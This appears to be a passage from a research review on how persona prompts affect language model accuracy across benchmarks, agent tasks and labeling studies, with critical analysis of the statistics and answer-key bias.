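| First | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | The original error was a fluke |
| Second | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 | The model never knew the answer reliably |
| Third | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 | Possible capability loss |

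The third question would be good evidence of lost ability if the replies contained no faulty premise and the control personas still did about as well as the baseline. The second question shows that the baseline needs repeated tries too, because the researcher selected these questions after the baseline got them right once, and some of those correct answers were probably lucky.

If the model answers correctly when asked again without the persona, it has the knowledge. This doesn't show whether the earlier failure was a refusal or lost ability, because both should disappear when the persona is removed. The researcher should ask in a new conversation, since a model that can still see its earlier wrong answer may repeat it.

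### When the answer key is wrong

All of these comparisons depend on a correct answer key, but the key for everyday questions about people may be written as if nobody were disabled. *Common Sense or Ableism?* (Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about what a light breakfast before work would help someone avoid. The answer in the key is "full stomach," but for a person with long COVID, "indigestion" may be more likely.

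Halevy and colleagues sampled 900 questions from CommonsenseQA, Social IQA and Physical IQA, three widely used tests of common sense. Five of the researchers looked for questions whose official answer would be impossible or extremely unlikely for someone with autism, long COVID or impaired vision. About 15% of the questions were flagged by at least one annotator with the relevant disability.

That figure is closer to an upper estimate than to a count of clear mistakes. The two annotators who shared a disability agreed in flagging at most 2.0% of the questions in any dataset. The paper also gives an overall agreement figure of 0.3%, but this can't be the combined total, because it is lower than some of the figures for individual disabilities.

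A faulty answer key can make a persona look less capable than it is. If a model answering as a person with long COVID chooses "indigestion," the scoring program marks it wrong, although the answer may be reasonable for that person. A coder might also record a faulty premise because the reply mentions the disability. That is fair if the question is about a stranger, since the persona has no reason to assume the stranger shares its disability. But the persona can reasonably draw on its own life to answer a question such as "What would you avoid?"

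A model can also match the answer key by ignoring a disability that should change the answer. Halevy and colleagues told three models that the person in each question had one of the three disabilities and checked whether the models changed their answers when the annotators thought they should. GPT-5's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to questions where the answer should change and those where it shouldn't, ranged from 34% to 55%. Always keeping the official answer would score 50%. The annotators often disagreed, so some of these apparent failures may be reasonable answers.

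The 15% applies to questions about daily life. A disability doesn't change the answer to a calculus problem, so faulty answer keys of this kind can't explain the drops in mathematics. But on a commonsense test, people with the relevant disability should review the questions whose results changed under the persona. In the constructed example, they would read 90 questions, including the 30 that went from wrong to right.

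## How much accuracy changes when refusals are rare

Accuracy can depend on the persona even when a model answers nearly every question. Luz de Araujo and Roth averaged each persona's accuracy over three tests: exam questions (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and questions about social groups (BBQ). In GPT-3.5, the best and worst of 162 personas were 20.77 percentage points apart. In GPT-4, the gap was 4.58 points, the smallest among the seven models tested.

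GPT-3.5 did best as an atheist and worst as a "person with fascism ideology." The seven models refused the fascist persona more often than any other ideological persona, so refusals may explain part of its low score. On BBQ, a model that plays a fascist convincingly will give prejudiced answers, which the test counts as wrong. The 20.77-point difference is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy changes with a religious or disabled persona.

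Personas rarely helped. Prompts with no persona got the best average MMLU score across the seven models. The psychologist persona ranked first on psychology questions but only 56th on the whole exam.

### Names and favorite colors

*Principled Personas* gives reason to doubt that more capable models learn to ignore irrelevant traits, as GPT-4's narrow range might suggest. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Refusals probably had little effect on the scores. In Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' experiment, five models from the same families refused at most 0.05% of the logical inference prompts, although those prompts asked about the persona in the third person.

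The study sets three requirements for a persona prompt:

- An expert in the subject should do at least as well as the model with no persona.
- An irrelevant attribute, such as a name, should make no difference.
- A relevant attribute, such as education, should change accuracy in the expected direction.

With expert personas, accuracy stayed level or improved on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The worst result came from Gemma 2 27B with very narrow experts, such as an expert in Minoan civilization for a question on that subject. The model did significantly worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

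Luz de Araujo and colleagues used Kendall's τ to test whether personas with more education scored higher, as expected. τ is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If personas with primary, high school and graduate education score 60%, 64% and 62%, two pairs are in the expected order and one is in the wrong order, so τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order on 51% to 88% of tasks. But the effect was small, as each step up in education added an average of 0.7 points. This implies a gap of about 3.5 points between an uneducated persona and one with a graduate education.

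Irrelevant attributes caused more problems. In tests with 12 names and six favorite colors, the lowest score in each set differed significantly from the baseline on 14% of tasks (Qwen2.5 3B with colors) to 59% (Llama 3.1 70B with colors and Llama 3.1 8B with names).

The lower figure may be due to chance alone. At a 5% threshold, about 2.5% of harmless details will look significantly harmful. If the tests are independent and the threshold isn't adjusted, the lowest-scoring of six colors will look harmful on about 14% of tasks (1 − 0.975⁶), and the lowest-scoring of 12 names on about 26%. Chance can't explain 59%, and a regression that used all the irrelevant personas, instead of only the lowest-scoring, also found a significant loss.

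Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, but prompting methods meant to improve robustness worked better in the two largest. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told the models that irrelevant attributes must not affect the quality of an answer, had them answer without a persona and then revise that answer in character, or combined the two methods. These methods generally lowered accuracy in the seven models with up to 27 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, they brought the accuracy losses from names and colors closer to zero, and expert personas kept their advantage.

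When a model revises an earlier answer to fit a persona, it tends to stay close to what it wrote without the persona, so a poorly educated character may know too much. Anyone who needs only the correct answer could stop after the first step, before the persona is added.

### The same persona under different prompts

A drop in accuracy under one prompt might disappear under another. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested five small open models with 41 personas on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They ran 48 combinations of four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are).

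They measure instability in accuracy, in the ranking of personas, and in which questions the model gets right. Suppose a model answers ten questions with a short prompt and again with a detailed one:

| Persona | Right with the short prompt | Right with the detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Religious person | Questions 1 to 6 | Questions 3 to 8 |
| Atheist | Any five | Any seven |

Accuracy instability is the difference in accuracy between two settings, averaged across personas. The difference is 0 points for the religious persona and 20 for the atheist persona, so the model's score is 10.

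The religious persona ranks first with the short prompt and second with the detailed one, so the standard deviation of its rank is 0.5. Ranking instability is this standard deviation multiplied by the typical spread in accuracy between personas, here 5 points, which gives 2.5. Multiplying by the spread makes rank changes among nearly tied personas count for less. With more than two settings, ranks from settings where personas differ more also get more weight.

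Question instability is the share of questions answered correctly in at least one setting that were not answered correctly in every setting. The religious persona got eight questions right in at least one setting but only four in both settings, so its instability is 1 − 4/8, or 50%, even though its accuracy did not change.

The results for the five models were:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Accuracy instability | Ranking instability | Question instability | Unreadable answers |
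|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8% | 0.1% |

Most refusals would leave no readable answer, so the last column limits how much of the change in accuracy refusals could explain. They can explain very little in the three larger models, but might explain more in Qwen2.5 1.5B. When Guerra-Solano and Li used the instruction from *Bias Runs Deep* about mirroring the persona's "knowledge and abilities," 25.5% of that model's answers were unreadable, compared with 13.2% when the prompt contained only the persona's name.

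The larger models were much more stable than the two smallest, although Qwen2.5 14B was slightly less stable than the 7B version in accuracy and ranking. Guerra-Solano and Li attribute this exception to the prompts that asked for an explanation, which helped the 14B model more.

Question instability depends heavily on the number of settings, since one miss in 48 attempts removes a question from the shared set. For Qwen2.5 14B, instability rose from 32.1% with 12 settings to 47.7% with 27 and 52.8% with all 48.

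The persona group made little difference to any of the three measures. One of the groups was a baseline pair ("a human" and no persona), so the instability seems to come more from the prompts and temperature than from the identities. The question format had the largest effect. The best and worst personas differed between one stable and one unstable setting, so two careful researchers using different settings could name different groups as disadvantaged.

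Guerra-Solano and Li also report that gender personas agreed less with each other than age personas did on which questions they got right. Part of this difference comes from how agreement is measured, because there are five gender personas and only three age personas. With more personas, there are more chances for one to miss a question.

### Agents that play cards and tidy houses

An agent's task takes several steps, which gives a persona more chances to affect the result. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2025) assigned 23 personas to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The personas covered gender, race or origin, religion and profession. The agents did household tasks in a simulated home, shopped online, played a competitive card game, ran commands on a computer and queried a database.

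The largest drop was in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3 fell from 71.2 to 45.0 as someone "from Africa." The paper calls this a 26.2% degradation, but it is a drop of 26.2 points, or 37% of the original score. The card game scores for race and origin were:

| Model | No persona | Black | White | Asian | From Africa | From Europe | From America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
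| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 65.6 | 77.0 | 47.8 | 45.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | 45.8 | 37.9 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 49.6 |

The table doesn't fit well with Cao and colleagues' view that these results show signs of human stereotypes. Each model did worst with a different persona. Qwen3 did worst as a White person, losing 23.8 points, while DeepSeek-V3 gained 5.8 points with that persona. DeepSeek-V3 lost 22.7 points as a Christian but improved as a Jewish person, and GPT-4o-mini improved slightly as a Christian.

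Seventeen of the 18 persona scores in the table are below the baseline. The average drop was 10.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 12.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.6 for Qwen3. Because nearly every persona lowers the score, the cause is probably something all the persona prompts share.

In each persona prompt, before the task, the user writes, "From now on, you are a" followed by the role, and a scripted assistant reply offers to help with any questions. The baseline leaves out this exchange. The offer suits a chatbot better than a card player, and it could have affected how the agent treated the game.

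A neutral-role control would use the same exchange and change only the identity, for example to "a human." If DeepSeek-V3 also lost about 12 points in that role, the African identity would account for roughly 14 points of the model's 26.2-point loss.

Even a 14-point difference might be partly due to chance. Cao and colleagues report no significance tests or repeated runs, and they don't say how many card games each persona played. If the score is a simple win rate, a fall from 71% to 45% would happen by chance about 9% of the time with 20 games per persona, but almost never with 200. That fall is also the largest of many differences, some of which would be large by chance.

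The household scores are easier to judge because they change in steps of two points, which suggests they are based on about 50 tasks. With that many tasks and a success rate of 72%, a score has a standard error of about six points. Across the race and origin personas, nine household scores rose, five fell and four stayed the same.

Cao and colleagues also link GPT-4o-mini's weaker performance on household tasks as a man to stereotypes about domestic skill. If there were 50 tasks, the model completed about 23 as a man, 28 as a woman and 26 with no persona. The five-task difference between man and woman is well within chance, and the model did best as a non-binary person, completing about 29.

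Scores on the computer and database tasks mostly changed by less than five points. The spacing between scores is consistent with about 144 computer tasks and 300 database tasks, so these results are somewhat more precise.

The study also doesn't report refusals or badly formatted commands, so the card game losses don't meet the earlier tests for lost ability. They do show that adding a role can make an agent much less reliable. That matters to a developer who wants a shopping assistant with a personality, even if the particular identity has little to do with the drop in reliability.

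### When every persona moves the same way

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern with better statistics. The researchers wrote 296 multiple-choice questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria and asked them in English, Igbo and a mixture of the two. They tested eight models with ten personas from two Igbo states, such as a professor or a widowed woman. Each question had the same correct answer for every persona.

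Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose with all ten personas, by 8.1 to 12.8 points. AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained for African languages, lost about five or six points with every persona. All 20 changes were significant by McNemar's test. GPT-4o mini gained an average of 1.6 points, and Llama 3.3 70B did significantly worse with nine of the ten personas. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B showed no significant change with any persona.

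Within a model, the choice of persona made less difference. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points on average, but its best and worst personas were only 4.7 points apart. In GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gap was at most 0.8 points. This agrees with Sorokovikova and colleagues, who found negligible differences between personas on MMLU.

Uzor and colleagues suggest that a persona makes Llama 3.1 8B answer more carefully. This is plausible, but they didn't include a neutral role to test it. They also didn't correct for multiple comparisons, which matters more for GPT-4o mini's small gains than for the larger changes.

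GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy appeared to fall by 8.5 points, but 60.5% of its replies were empty because its reasoning used up the length limit. When it answered, it was right 97.0% of the time. The personas may have lowered its score only by making empty replies more common. Uzor and colleagues fixed this problem for GPT-OSS 120B by raising the limit and rerunning 5,640 prompts that had produced empty replies. All the new replies contained a valid option.

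### Hate speech, common sense and sentiment

In January 2026, *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* compared persona and baseline scores in three newer models, with three runs for each condition. The models labeled 500 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal under 21 personas. They also answered commonsense questions and judged the sentiment of sentences under 12 personas that combined age, gender and ethnicity.

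| Model | Hate speech, baseline | Hate speech, personas | Common sense, baseline | Common sense, personas | Sentiment, baseline | Sentiment, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.8 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 45.6 | 45.9 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 43.8 | 70.4 | 69.1 | 95.4 | 92.1 |

The commonsense scores are accuracy. The others are F1 scores, which fall when a model misses posts that should have a label or applies the label to posts that shouldn't. The hate speech score gives the three labels equal weight, so the many normal posts don't dominate it.

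Persona and baseline scores were very close in GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Medium. Qwen3-32B lost 7.1 points on hate speech and 3.3 on sentiment.

Personas with similar average scores can still differ on individual answers. GPT-OSS-120B's left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas disagreed on the label for 26.2% of the posts. Some of that disagreement would probably also occur between repeated runs of one persona, but the left-wing persona chose "hate speech" significantly more often than the other two.

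The study also measured how far each label was from the correct one on a scale from normal to offensive to hate speech. By this measure, 11 of Mistral's 21 personas were significantly better than the baseline, while 16 of Qwen3's were significantly worse. All three models tended to label posts too harshly, and several of Mistral's personas reduced that tendency.

The persona prompt told the model to imagine a whole life shaped by the trait, and the baseline had no such instruction. One persona, "not lonely," is about as close to a neutral role as this study has. With it, Mistral's average error fell from 0.717 steps to 0.552, almost the same as with its best persona, the atheist. Qwen3's error barely changed, from 0.588 to 0.587.

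This suggests that the role-play instruction itself helped Mistral, while Qwen3's losses depended more on the trait. The evidence is weak because "not lonely" was among the best personas for both models, and a truly neutral role might have done worse.

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) likewise found that the effect depends on the model and the task. Prompts with one to three demographic attributes improved four of five models' agreement with human labels for toxic language. For politeness, four of the five did best with no demographic information. Mentioning age improved Mistral's emotion labels by 12.9 points, while DeepSeek did best without a persona on every task tested.

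### What is known about current models

GPT-OSS-120B has been the most consistent of the 2025 models. Its accuracy changed by 0.3 points on the Igbo questions, and its average scores changed by at most 0.4 points on the three labeling tasks. However, none of these tests used a disability persona, and a model that is stable on multiple-choice questions may not be stable as an agent.

Newer training doesn't necessarily make a model less sensitive to personas. Zhou and colleagues compared seven open models, including Qwen3.5, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Depending on the model, the average persona effect after this training was 0.76 to 4.96 times its earlier size. In OLMo-3, the first stage of the training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. These results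 measure changes in opinions and decisions, so they don't show whether the models make more mistakes.

Most other results for recent models come from tests with user personas. Gupta and colleagues measured a small drop in correct code from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Wang and colleagues found losses of at most 4.3% in models including GPT-5.4 mini. A brief search of research preprints found no accuracy tests with assigned demographic personas for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, though such tests may exist elsewhere.
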